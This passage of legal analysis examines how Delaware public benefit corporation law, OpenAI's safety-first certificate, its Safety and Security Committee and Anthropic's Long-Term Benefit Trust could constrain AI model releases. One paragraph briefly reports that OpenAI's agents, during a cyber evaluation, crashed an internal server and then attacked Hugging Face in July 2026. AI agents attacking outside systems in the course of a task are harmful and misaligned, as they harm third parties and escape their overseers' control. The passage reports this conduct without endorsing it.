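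The remaining conditions were that the directors had informed themselves and that their decision was not waste. The second was met because MPower had received cash that it badly needed. On the first, Cook noted that the statute does not define "informed" and that lawyers could argue about how strictly to read the word in a sale of control. He did not choose between the business judgment rule and enhanced scrutiny, because the stockholders failed under both. They had already admitted that they could not show gross negligence, so they failed under the business judgment rule. Enhanced scrutiny required them to plead facts about the three interests that the committee had to balance, but their complaint discussed only the search for a better deal, which concerned the stockholders' own money.

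In a later brief, the stockholders argued instead that the committee could not claim the protection of a statute about balancing because nothing in the record showed that it had balanced anything. This has some intuitive appeal, since directors who really weighed students' interests against investors' should be able to show it. But the defendants did not have to prove anything at this stage. The complaint had to contain facts suggesting that no balancing took place. It contained none, and the stockholders could not add the accusation in a brief.

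The dismissal is therefore not evidence that the committee weighed the students' interests. The law firm Cooley tells its clients that MPower won because the stockholders never pleaded a failure to balance, and that the record did not show the committee had done the balancing.

### What the decision settled

Cook based the dismissal on Section 365(b). He ruled that a plaintiff must plead facts that take a decision outside the section's safe harbor, and that the safe harbor's last condition is the test for waste. He also ruled that directors within the safe harbor have committed no breach, so nobody can have helped them commit one, which ended the claim against the two funds. Exculpation, by contrast, only spares directors from paying damages, so outsiders who helped them commit a breach may still be liable.

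His conclusion about *Revlon* is a little less secure. He presented it as the answer to the main question in the case, and the law firms that wrote about the decision treat it as part of the ruling. But the safe harbor would have ended the suit whether or not the committee had a duty to get the best price, so a later judge who disagreed could call the conclusion unnecessary.

Several other passages were plainly unnecessary to decide the case. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have found no sign of unreasonable balancing, and would almost certainly also have dismissed the claim under Section 144 and the company's exculpation clause. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, note that the court "did not squarely decide" those last two points. Other judges may find these passages persuasive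 but don't have to follow them.

The most important of these remarks for AI developers concerns bad faith. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably plead it by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. He added that Section 365(c) seems to rule out damages on such a claim when there is no conflict of interest, but he did not decide the point because the defendants had not relied on that subsection. He also left open whose conflict matters. If only the directors who made the decision count, an independent committee keeps the protection even when other board members have a stake, whereas a rule covering the whole board might remove it because of one conflicted colleague.

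### An early launch at a public benefit corporation

Suppose the hypothetical company that cut its model's safety testing from eight weeks to two is a public benefit corporation. Its board, unlike an ordinary one, has to consider that the extra tests would have reduced outsiders' expected losses by $200 million. Once the board takes that into account, an early launch looks wrong.

The directors would answer that revenue pays for safety research, that less careful developers may lead the field if a careful one falls behind, and that customers could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. A sceptic would find some of this self-serving, since nearly every commercial decision can be described as good for the mission in the long run. But under Section 365(b) the judge doesn't ask whether the answers are convincing. If the directors' slide deck covered the test results,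 the people at risk and the company's public purpose, and no director had a personal stake, the stockholder would lose about as quickly as at an ordinary corporation.

If the deck contained only sales forecasts, the rival's launch date, and the risks to the company, the directors of an ordinary corporation might be well enough informed. With the same deck, directors of a public benefit corporation would know nothing about two of the three interests they had to balance. This is the only way the company's status could plausibly bring closer review of a launch, because it expands what directors must know before the law protects them.

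Cook wrote that a plaintiff must plead that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests", and Cooley takes this to mean a failure on all three. Read literally, that would protect any board that had studied its revenue, as nearly every board has. The facts support a narrower reading. The MPower stockholders had complained only about the financial side, and Cook's point was that this was not enough. He was not ruling on a board that was fully informed about its finances but uninformed about the public. Protecting such a board would leave very little of the duty to balance, so a court would probably find a way to avoid doing so.

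A stockholder who got this far would still have trouble getting a remedy. Section 365(c) and the exculpation clause would together rule out damages against directors without conflicts. In a derivative suit, that would also make it hard to show that asking the board to sue was futile, so the suit could end before a judge considered the launch. She might do better to sue in her own name and ask for a court order instead of money. Section 367 mentions individual suits as well as derivative ones, but a court might decide that a bad launch harmed the company and not her personally.

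Timing also affects whether a court order would be useful. A judge could tell a board to reconsider its decision with proper information while a model is still in testing, or while the company runs it on its own servers and can withdraw it. Once the company has published the model for anyone to download, no order would be useful.

### A better complaint

The stockholder should first request records under Section 220, which the MPower plaintiffs did not do. The minimum holding in Section 367 applies to suits that enforce the balancing duty, so by its terms it shouldn't stop someone with a few shares from requesting documents. She would want the minutes of the meeting that shortened the tests, the materials that directors received, and the papers of any committee responsible for safety. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of its filing were Vas Narasimhan,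 chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

She should also get the company's latest benefit statement. Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on the objectives and standards its board has set for its public benefit and for the people it affects, with facts about its progress. The board chooses its own standards, and unless the charter or bylaws require more, the company need not publish the statement or have anyone check it. Boston 25 News reports experts' concern that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. A self-chosen standard can still help a stockholder in court. If a board has told stockholders that it judges releases by certain test results, and its papers show that it approved a model without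 seeing them, the stockholder has a concrete fact to plead.

The complaint should then set out what the directors knew about each interest. A strong one might allege facts about the process: the board saw thirty slides on sales and none on misuse, the safety committee did not meet between the decision to shorten the tests and the launch, and no director received the report that the company's own engineers had written on likely victims. An allegation that the board gave too little weight to the report would probably fail, because the plaintiff would be conceding that the directors were informed.

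A lack of evidence carries more weight after a stockholder has requested the company's records. The MPower stockholders relied on a lack of evidence without having looked for any. When a company has handed over all its minutes and board papers on a subject, and they contain no trace of a discussion that should be there, Delaware judges have sometimes inferred that it never happened. To get that inference, a stockholder would have to request the full set and get the company to confirm that nothing is missing.

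Well-advised companies will try to leave no such gap. After the decision, the law firm Wachtell Lipton warned in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) that the form is "not a free pass", and that directors need a clear record showing that they considered the relevant interests. Cooley expects large minority investors to ask for records first and advises boards to write their minutes accordingly. Release decisions will probably come with a paragraph on the affected public and another on the mission. Writing these may make some boards think more carefully, but it will also make it harder for the next plaintiff to write a complaint.

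### How many shares a plaintiff needs

The H2O casebook notes that Delaware law sets no minimum holding for a derivative suit at an ordinary corporation, so a person with one share can bring one. But under Section 367, plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty at a public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. In 2019, the section covered only derivative suits, as the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows. The current version covers individual suits and every other kind, so a stockholder cannot avoid the minimum by calling her suit something other than derivative.

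The rule has little effect at a small company. MPower's stockholders, with 30%, easily met it. At a private company the size of OpenAI, it excludes almost everyone. OpenAI announced a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, and 2% of that is about $17 billion. In November, Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that investors had put in money at that valuation, which would raise the minimum to $25 billion. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation from OpenAI. Both minimums are approximate because the statute counts shares, and a headline valuation may include shares that employees have not yet received.

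Individual investors put about $3 billion into OpenAI through banks in the March round, according to The Rio Times. If they all sued together, they would hold about 0.35% of the company, less than a fifth of the stake they would need. Even if the November round raises its full $20 billion, its investors would together get only about 1.6%, which is also too little. The investors that could sue alone include Nvidia and SoftBank, which each committed $30 billion earlier in the year, and Amazon, which committed $50 billion. At the March valuation, $30 billion would be about 3.5%. Nvidia makes the chips that AI developers buy and Amazon sells cloud computing, so neither has an obvious reason to sue for a slower release.

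Listing on an exchange makes the ownership requirement much easier to meet at a large company. Two percent of any company worth more than $100 million is worth more than $2 million, so the $2 million test applies. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would have been worth about $30 billion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and at that price about 20,600 shares meet the $2 million test. A pension fund could easily qualify. Some of Anthropic's employees could too, since the offering made thousands of them millionaires, and a few worried employees could pool their shares.

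New investors would face one more restriction in a derivative suit, because Section 367 leaves in place Section 327's rule that a plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the decision she challenges. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 could not bring a derivative suit over a model the company released that summer, but could bring one over a model it released after her purchase.

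OpenAI has delayed its share offering, so the 2% test still applies to it. If it lists at its reported valuation, the minimum holding will immediately fall from about $25 billion to $2 million. A stockholder who meets that minimum will still have to overcome the safe harbor.

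## Does putting safety above profit give courts a rule to apply?

Putting safety above profit gives courts only a partial rule. OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to consider stockholders' profits when deciding questions of safety, and a judge could enforce that ban if a plaintiff proved that the directors had considered them. But the charter does not specify how much danger is acceptable, so a board that considered only humanity's interests would comply even if it chose badly. Anthropic's purpose clause contains no such ban. The company relies instead on a trust that chooses directors, and its stockholders can end the trust.

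### What OpenAI's directors must disregard

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit parent would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, could challenge the plan. OpenAI dropped the plan after talks with both offices, and in October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to a version that kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general won. The group, which includes a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest lawyers, had campaigned against the original plan.

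The most important concession for a court concerns the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's certificate of incorporation to make them consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection has almost identical wording.

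The certificate provides that on these issues the directors "must solely consider the Mission" (quoted in Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity.

Under ordinary balancing, directors may give profit little weight, but on a safety question OpenAI's directors have to give it none. They also cannot separately weigh the interests of people affected by the company's products, since those come under "any other interest". If a new model would help criminals break into small firms' networks, the directors could consider the firms' owners only as members of humanity.

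Section 365 requires balancing, so a stockholder might object that a charter cannot remove that requirement for a whole class of decisions. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have expected this objection. The sentence containing the rule includes the words "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors", so the company can argue that it did the balancing in advance and decided that safety outweighs profit. Both agreements also tie the rule to Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which allows a charter to limit the board's usual authority. The argument is reasonable but untested.

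The certificate also provides that directors and officers who comply with the rule, or help others comply, breach no duty and are not liable. This protects them only when they choose caution. A stockholder who thinks the board held a model back too long would first have to show that the delay was not a safety decision, while one who thinks the board put revenue first can at least argue that it breached the charter.

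"Safety above profit" describes the rule only loosely. The rule bars directors from counting profit as a reason and leaves them to consider the mission, which is broader than safety. The certificate uses the word "safely", but in a sentence about work that the company "may" support. In 2019 the mission still called for safe artificial general intelligence. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, argued in Fortune (2026) that the changes to the mission statement show OpenAI making profits "a higher priority than the safety of its products". That may be too strong, given that the certificate excludes profit from safety decisions. But a director who honestly believed that humanity would gain more from an early release than a late one could vote for the early release without breaking the rule.

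### What the Safety and Security Committee can block

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, whose directors owe their duties to the mission and the public. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and does not sit on the company's board. He may attend all of the board's meetings, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that he receives everything its directors receive on safety and security.

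The agreements required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's usual risk thresholds for release. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee has used this authority. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back.

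The committee's power to stop a release does not oblige it to stop one. If it approved a dangerous model, a critic would have to show that its members had failed in their duty to the mission, and courts also give directors of charities some deference. The critic might do better arguing that the members had no means of doing the job. They are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company.

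### How a judge could use a ban on reasons

Courts can apply a rule about which reasons a decision-maker may consider. American judges already set aside decisions by government agencies when officials relied on a factor that Congress told them to ignore. The judge does not have to know the right answer and usually sends the matter back for a fresh decision. A Delaware court could, in principle, order OpenAI's board to reconsider a release without regard to revenue. The main difference is that agencies, unlike boards, usually have to publish their reasons.

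Suppose the invented company that cut its safety testing from eight weeks to two had OpenAI's rule in its charter, and the directors' slide deck contained sales forecasts and the rival's launch date. That deck might protect the directors of an ordinary corporation, but under OpenAI's rule it would be evidence against them, because directors who may not consider profit have little reason to study a sales forecast before deciding how long to test.

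If safety comes before profit, the $100 million in sales that the delay would have cost no longer counts, and neither does the $20 million that the company could have expected to save by waiting. The $200 million reduction in outsiders' expected losses still counts, and is weighed against any good the model would do people in those six weeks.

As at any public benefit corporation, well-advised directors could still argue that revenue and a lead over rivals serve the mission. OpenAI's ownership makes this defence easier. At the restructuring the Foundation held 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and it has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. A higher share price therefore gives a charity more money to spend on humanity. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and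 Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed.

The plaintiff therefore needs evidence of the directors' actual motives. A message urging colleagues to launch before a funding round closed would be excellent evidence, but a records request will usually produce only minutes and board papers, in which careful directors will give acceptable reasons. OpenAI's overlapping boards make motive even harder to prove. As of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, where they must consider profit when setting prices but ignore it when deciding whether a model is safe.

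Even if all the directors honestly ignored profit, some might think that two weeks of testing served humanity best, and others eight. Both groups would have followed the rule of putting safety above profit, so a judge could not use it to choose between them. A charter could contain a more definite rule, such as a ban on releasing any model until outside testers had confirmed that it could not run a cyberattack by itself. A judge could apply that rule with help from an expert witness.

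OpenAI's other documents do not give courts a rule either. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, but Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and that it set out no safeguards for models at the highest level, "critical". OpenAI had just placed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level for cyber capabilities. The company had promised a revision, but that month the framework still contained no standard a judge could apply to Astra.

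OpenAI makes a more concrete promise in its Charter, a public statement of principles separate from the certificate. The company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attorneys general required the company to publish these principles and use them in carrying out the mission. But according to Not For Private Gain, the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate.

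### Who decides what counts as a safety matter?

The rule covers only "safety and security issues", so directors who want to consider profit have a reason to argue that a decision falls outside it. If tests show that a model can write malware, whether to release it is plainly a safety issue. A computing budget is less clearly one, although it determines how much testing the company can do. Whether a military contract or a campaign against a safety bill counts is also debatable. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying.

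The agreements define the phrase only in part. It includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and the company board's decisions on the same matters. The committee can therefore bring a decision under the rule by taking it up. If the committee never hears of a decision, the company's managers have in effect decided whether the rule covers it. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Two documents that might clarify it, the contract with the committee and a 2024 board resolution on the committee's authority, were not public.

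Fried and Reiter think the rule could apply widely, because many AI projects raise some question of safety. A court would probably not simply accept the company's view of what counts as a safety issue. Delaware judges do not defer to directors on what a certificate means, because that is a question of law. The California memorandum also leaves the question of whether a director is independent to "the determination of the PBC Board", but its paragraph on safety has no such words. A judge could infer that the two sides did not mean to let the board decide the scope of the rule. Disputes over facts would be harder for a challenger to win. If directors honestly concluded that a cheaper data centre was no less secure, a judge would be reluctant to hold that they should have treated the choice as a safety matter.

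Many safety decisions never reach a director. Not For Private Gain, relying partly on OpenAI's own account, describes the weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. These were clearly safety decisions, but the rule governs the board's reasons, and there is no public sign that the board or the committee took part. A stockholder would have to argue instead that the directors had failed to oversee the company.

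### Who can enforce the promises?

A stockholder can sue over a breach of the certificate, since Delaware courts treat it as a contract among the company, its directors and its stockholders. A small stockholder could argue that the rule on safety is separate from the balancing requirement, and that her suit is therefore not subject to Section 367's minimum holding or Section 365(c)'s protection against damages. If the court agreed, directors who knowingly broke the rule might have to pay damages.

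OpenAI would reply that the rule is its way of balancing, and would quote the words "having considered the appropriate balance". The language that helps make the rule valid could therefore also make it harder to enforce.

The Foundation can enforce the committee's approval right because it is a party to the contract. More simply, it can remove any of the company's directors, all of whom it appoints. Other investors can also remove directors, but only with two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation then picks the replacements. These powers would be strong if the Foundation were independent of the company, but for now most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be using the powers against themselves. The agreements require a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board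 to be in place within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not named one by September 2026.

That leaves the attorneys general. The California memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, not the company that builds the models. The paragraph on safety is also a representation that the certificate "contains a provision" of the right kind. Deleting the provision would be an obvious breach, but if the directors left it in place and ignored it, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the nonprofit had kept its word.

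Charity law probably gives the officials a stronger basis to act. The Foundation's directors must act to further the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could therefore step in if those directors retained company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Neither agreement gives members of the public a right to sue.

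The officials also have better information than most stockholders. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. An attorney general could therefore go to court before OpenAI weakened the structure, but no notice is required before OpenAI releases a model.

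### Could the mission's guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter approach these arrangements from the investors' side. They define "guardians" as people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission, and they argue that fiduciary duties barely constrain OpenAI's guardians. On safety, the directors must ignore investors altogether. On everything else, a board could, for example, give profit a weight of 20% and split the rest between the mission and the people affected. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before any court had interpreted the safe harbor for balancing decisions. The dismissal in *Drakes Landing* two months later supports their reading of the safe harbor.

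Their example of the danger is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors empowered to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever arranged for the licensee to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. The decision had hurt investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

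Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The company nearly collapsed, Altman came back, and some researchers reputed to care most about safety later left to start rival firms. During the crisis OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die", and one of them answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. If a court accepted that dismissing a chief executive was a safety issue, the 2025 certificate would give that director a strong defence.

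Two cases are not much evidence, and Fried and Reiter admit that OpenAI's directors may have had motives other than safety. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would be safer now if the directors had left Altman in place. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. Still, the legal part of the argument holds up without the history, and investors who think OpenAI's board is too cautious have almost no claim.

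Most critics worry instead that guardians will do too little, because they depend on investors for money, on founders for leadership, and on employees whose pay is partly in shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen too. They also doubt that guardians at one or two firms would help society much, because rivals without guardians would take up whatever the careful firms declined.

The certificate expressly protects directors who give up profit on a safety matter, but directors who put profit ahead of safety violate it, so a court would treat the two differently. Investors are best placed to sue over such a violation, but they may well have gained from it, so an attorney general would probably have to bring the case.

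### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The purpose clause in Anthropic's prospectus calls for "responsible" development of AI, which is closer to a safety standard than anything in OpenAI's mission statement. But the clause does not put the purpose ahead of returns on any subject, so the ordinary duty to balance applies. Someone who bought shares after reading it could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised to pursue profit alone, and she could not hold the directors to a promise to put the mission first.

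OpenAI, which has delayed its share offering, says in *Our structure* that its structure ensures that mission and commercial success "advance together". A prospectus would have to state more plainly that in some decisions directors may not consider share buyers' returns at all. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's control and the committee's contractual rights will survive an offering.

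Anthropic's distinguishing feature is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors and elect a share of the board that was to grow into a majority. Their main power is therefore to choose directors, who owe the same duties as the rest of the board. The 2023 description did not include a power to veto releases, which OpenAI's committee has.

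The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' returns with its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic could enforce the Trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but members of the public could not. An attorney general would also have a weaker basis for intervening than with the OpenAI Foundation, because the Trust, unlike the Foundation, is not a charity.

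A judge deciding whether a trustee had chosen the wrong director would have even less guidance than one reviewing a model release, since honest people could disagree about which candidate would best balance the company's competing interests. Courts could more easily judge a trustee who took money in exchange for a board seat, because they know how to deal with disloyalty.

Stockholders have a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. A supermajority of them can end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed, a power that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Fried and Reiter expect this power to discourage the trustees from doing too much, but also to make them more likely to do too little. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majorities would rise as the Trust's powers grew. If stockholders voted to end the Trust because they wanted faster releases, a court would have little to review, since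 stockholders who do not control a company may generally vote in their own interest.

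## When do personal interests remove the protection?

Personal interests remove the protection when the people behind a decision stand to gain something that the other stockholders will not share. An executive who launches a model early to raise the value of her shares does not have this kind of conflict, even if the launch endangers everyone else, because the other stockholders want the same gain. She does have one if she launches early to help a second company that she owns.

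### How a conflict changes the case

The judge first looks at who made the decision. If most of the directors had no personal stake in it and did not answer to anyone who did, the business judgment rule usually still applies even if one director had a conflict. At the invented company with nine directors, a stockholder would normally need to show that five had conflicts. She could also show that one conflicted director dominated or deceived the others, or that a controlling stockholder received a special benefit. If she succeeds, the defendants have to prove that the decision was entirely fair.

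In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that fairness has two parts, which judges weigh together. Fair dealing covers who started the deal, when, how the parties negotiated and what the directors knew. Fair price covers the deal's financial terms.

Directors who lose the protection can still win the case. The venture capital funds that had invested in Trados, a software company, held preferred stock, which entitled them to payment before the common stockholders. In 2005 their representatives on the board helped approve a $60 million sale of the company. The preferred stockholders and the managers received all the money, and the common stockholders got nothing. Laster decided in 2013 that most of the board had a conflict and that the directors had hardly considered the common stockholders. The directors still won, after eight years and a trial, because they proved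 that the common shares were already worthless before the sale.

The entire fairness test suits a sale better than a launch, because a launch has no price to compare with a fair one. For a launch, a judge would probably ask how the directors decided and whether it was a reasonable risk for the company. The test would still be fairness to the company and its stockholders, not to the public.

### Shares and pay

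Suppose that waiting six more weeks to launch a model would cost the company $10 million in sales but save it $20 million in expected losses from an incident. Launching early would then cost the company $10 million on average. A founder with 20% of the shares would lose $2 million, so her shares give her a reason to wait and create no conflict. A chief executive with 0.1% would lose only $10,000. If his contract pays him $5 million for releasing the model before the company goes public, the bonus creates a conflict by giving him a strong reason to launch early.

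Courts usually see stock ownership as a reason to trust directors, because directors who own shares gain and lose with the other shareholders. A director may still have a conflict if her shares carry special rights, as in the Trados case. Judges are sceptical when plaintiffs argue that a director accepted a bad deal because she needed cash urgently.

Pay tied to revenue works in much the same way. A bonus for higher sales is an ordinary way to motivate executives, and a board without conflicts can approve it under the business judgment rule. Hoping for a share offering isn't a conflict either, since other stockholders also gain when they can sell more easily. But a payment that depends on the offering and goes only to a few executives is a conflict if it is large enough, given their wealth, to affect their judgment.

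Even then, the chief executive has only one vote out of nine. If the other directors knew about his bonus and approved the launch anyway, the stockholder would probably lose. If he hid bad test results from them to collect the bonus, she would have a good claim against him for disloyalty, which exculpation does not cover. She would still have to overcome the board's control of the company's claims.

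Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code applies the same rule on shares to public benefit corporations. It also covers any "other interest" in the stock, which seems to include stock options.

The rule that owning shares does not by itself create a conflict is odder at a benefit corporation than at an ordinary company, because a director who owns $300 million in shares has a large stake in one of the interests that she must balance. But if shares alone created a conflict, nearly every start-up director would have one, and the safe harbor for balancing decisions would protect almost nobody. Delaware in effect accepted some bias towards profit in order to let directors own shares.

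A real conflict of interest has more serious consequences at a benefit corporation because it removes Section 365(c)'s protection for directors who fail to balance competing interests. If a director with a hidden stake in a chip supplier ignored the public's interests, a court could treat this as disloyalty and make her pay damages.

### Suppliers, rivals and founders in control

A director's stake in a supplier can create a conflict of interest in a safety decision that looks like ordinary budgeting. Suppose a director owns a large part of a chipmaker, and the board moves $500 million from safety staff to new chips. The other stockholders pay for the chips, but the director also profits from the sale. A large stake in a rival is at least as bad, because the director may gain when her own company does badly.

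Pressure from a supplier is harder to challenge. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, cited by Fried and Reiter, argues that technology firms with influence over AI start-ups may use it to put their own interests ahead of safety. A chipmaker that owns 3% of an AI company's shares and doesn't control it owes the other stockholders no fiduciary duties, so it is free to push for a faster launch. But if one of the chipmaker's executives sits on the AI company's board, that executive owes duties to both companies and should stay out of decisions about buying the chipmaker's chips. The directors chosen by one of MPower's lenders likewise stayed out of the vote on the rescue deal.

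Founders often control their companies' votes, and directors may hesitate to oppose someone who can replace them. But a founder's control brings stricter review only if the founder also gets something that the other stockholders do not. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, but if Meta released a dangerous model and its shares fell, his would fall too.

Keeping control of a company can itself be a special benefit. In November 2026, Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that the court had blocked a restructuring of Cloudflare's stock designed to preserve its founders' control, and had cleared the way for the company to seek an immediate appeal. Meta faces a similar challenge to its plan to create non-voting shares. *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* (Rutz, 2026) reports that the court will hear the request for an injunction in early January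 2027, before the plan takes effect on January 19. Both disputes are about who will run the companies and do not challenge the founders' product decisions.

Courts have also disagreed about who is in control. In 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion. It found that he controlled the company for that deal, although he owned only about 22% of the shares. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation in December 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* notes that the justices did not address whether Musk had control or whether the package was unfair. Morris James, another law firm, quotes the justices as saying they had "varying views on the liability determination".

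Delaware's legislature has since made control harder to prove in later cases. A stockholder with less than half the votes and no right to choose most of the board now counts as controlling only if they have at least a third of the votes and power over the company's management.

### The 2025 safe harbors

That definition was part of a rewrite of Section 144, Delaware's conflict-of-interest statute, which the governor signed on March 25, 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). Until then, an independent committee's approval of a controlling stockholder's deal usually only shifted the burden of proof, so the plaintiff had to show that the deal was unfair. To regain the protection of the business judgment rule, the company also needed the approval of the other stockholders.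 The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in a 2024 case about Match Group that this applied to every kind of deal in which a controller received a special benefit. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the new law as a response to the uncertainty that such rulings caused.

According to the H2O casebook, a conflicted deal with a director or officer can now be protected in three main ways. Directors with no stake in the deal can approve it in good faith, without gross negligence and knowing the important facts, the disinterested stockholders can approve it in an informed vote, or the deal can be proven fair. Similar rules cover most deals with a controlling stockholder, so approval by either a committee or the stockholders is enough. The company needs both only when a controller buys out the public stockholders, and even then not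 if the deal is fair.

A deal that meets the safe harbor conditions can't lead to damages or a court order over the conflict. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) adds that the amendments also apply to earlier conduct, except in cases already pending on February 17, 2025.

A stockholder of Clearway, an energy company, argued that SB 21's safe harbors were unconstitutional, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld them in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* on February 27, 2026. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that the safe harbors do not unlawfully take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant fair remedies, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that had already arisen. The decision was unanimous, so lawyers for an AI executive with a conflict of interest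 can now rely on the statute with some confidence. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have an informed committee, the minority stockholders or both approve deals with a controlling stockholder.

These safe harbors now extend to some corporate acts, but not to an ordinary model release. The old Section 144 applied to a "contract or transaction". A draft of the Delaware State Senate's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025) replaced "contract" with "act", and Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) describes the enacted protections as covering some corporate "acts and transactions". A release is an act, but the section deals with acts between the company and a director, officer or controlling stockholder, or a business in which one of them has an interest, and with acts that give a controller a special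 benefit.

Most launches therefore fall outside the safe harbors but rarely need them, because the business judgment rule already protects a launch approved by directors without conflicts. The safe harbors could matter if a controlling founder timed a launch to help another of his companies. He could then argue that a committee's approval protected him, and a stockholder challenging the launch would have to attack the committee's independence, good faith or care.

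### Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 while he was chief executive and a director of Tesla, then a Delaware corporation. Tesla works on self-driving cars and robots, so the two companies wanted many of the same engineers and chips. Tesla stockholders filed three suits in Delaware in 2024, two of them about xAI.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), Rhode Island's public pension fund alleged that Musk had taken a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla and hired Tesla employees to work for Twitter and xAI. A Cleveland pension fund and two individuals alleged that he had also diverted microchips to both companies and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. They accused Tesla's directors of failing to oversee him.

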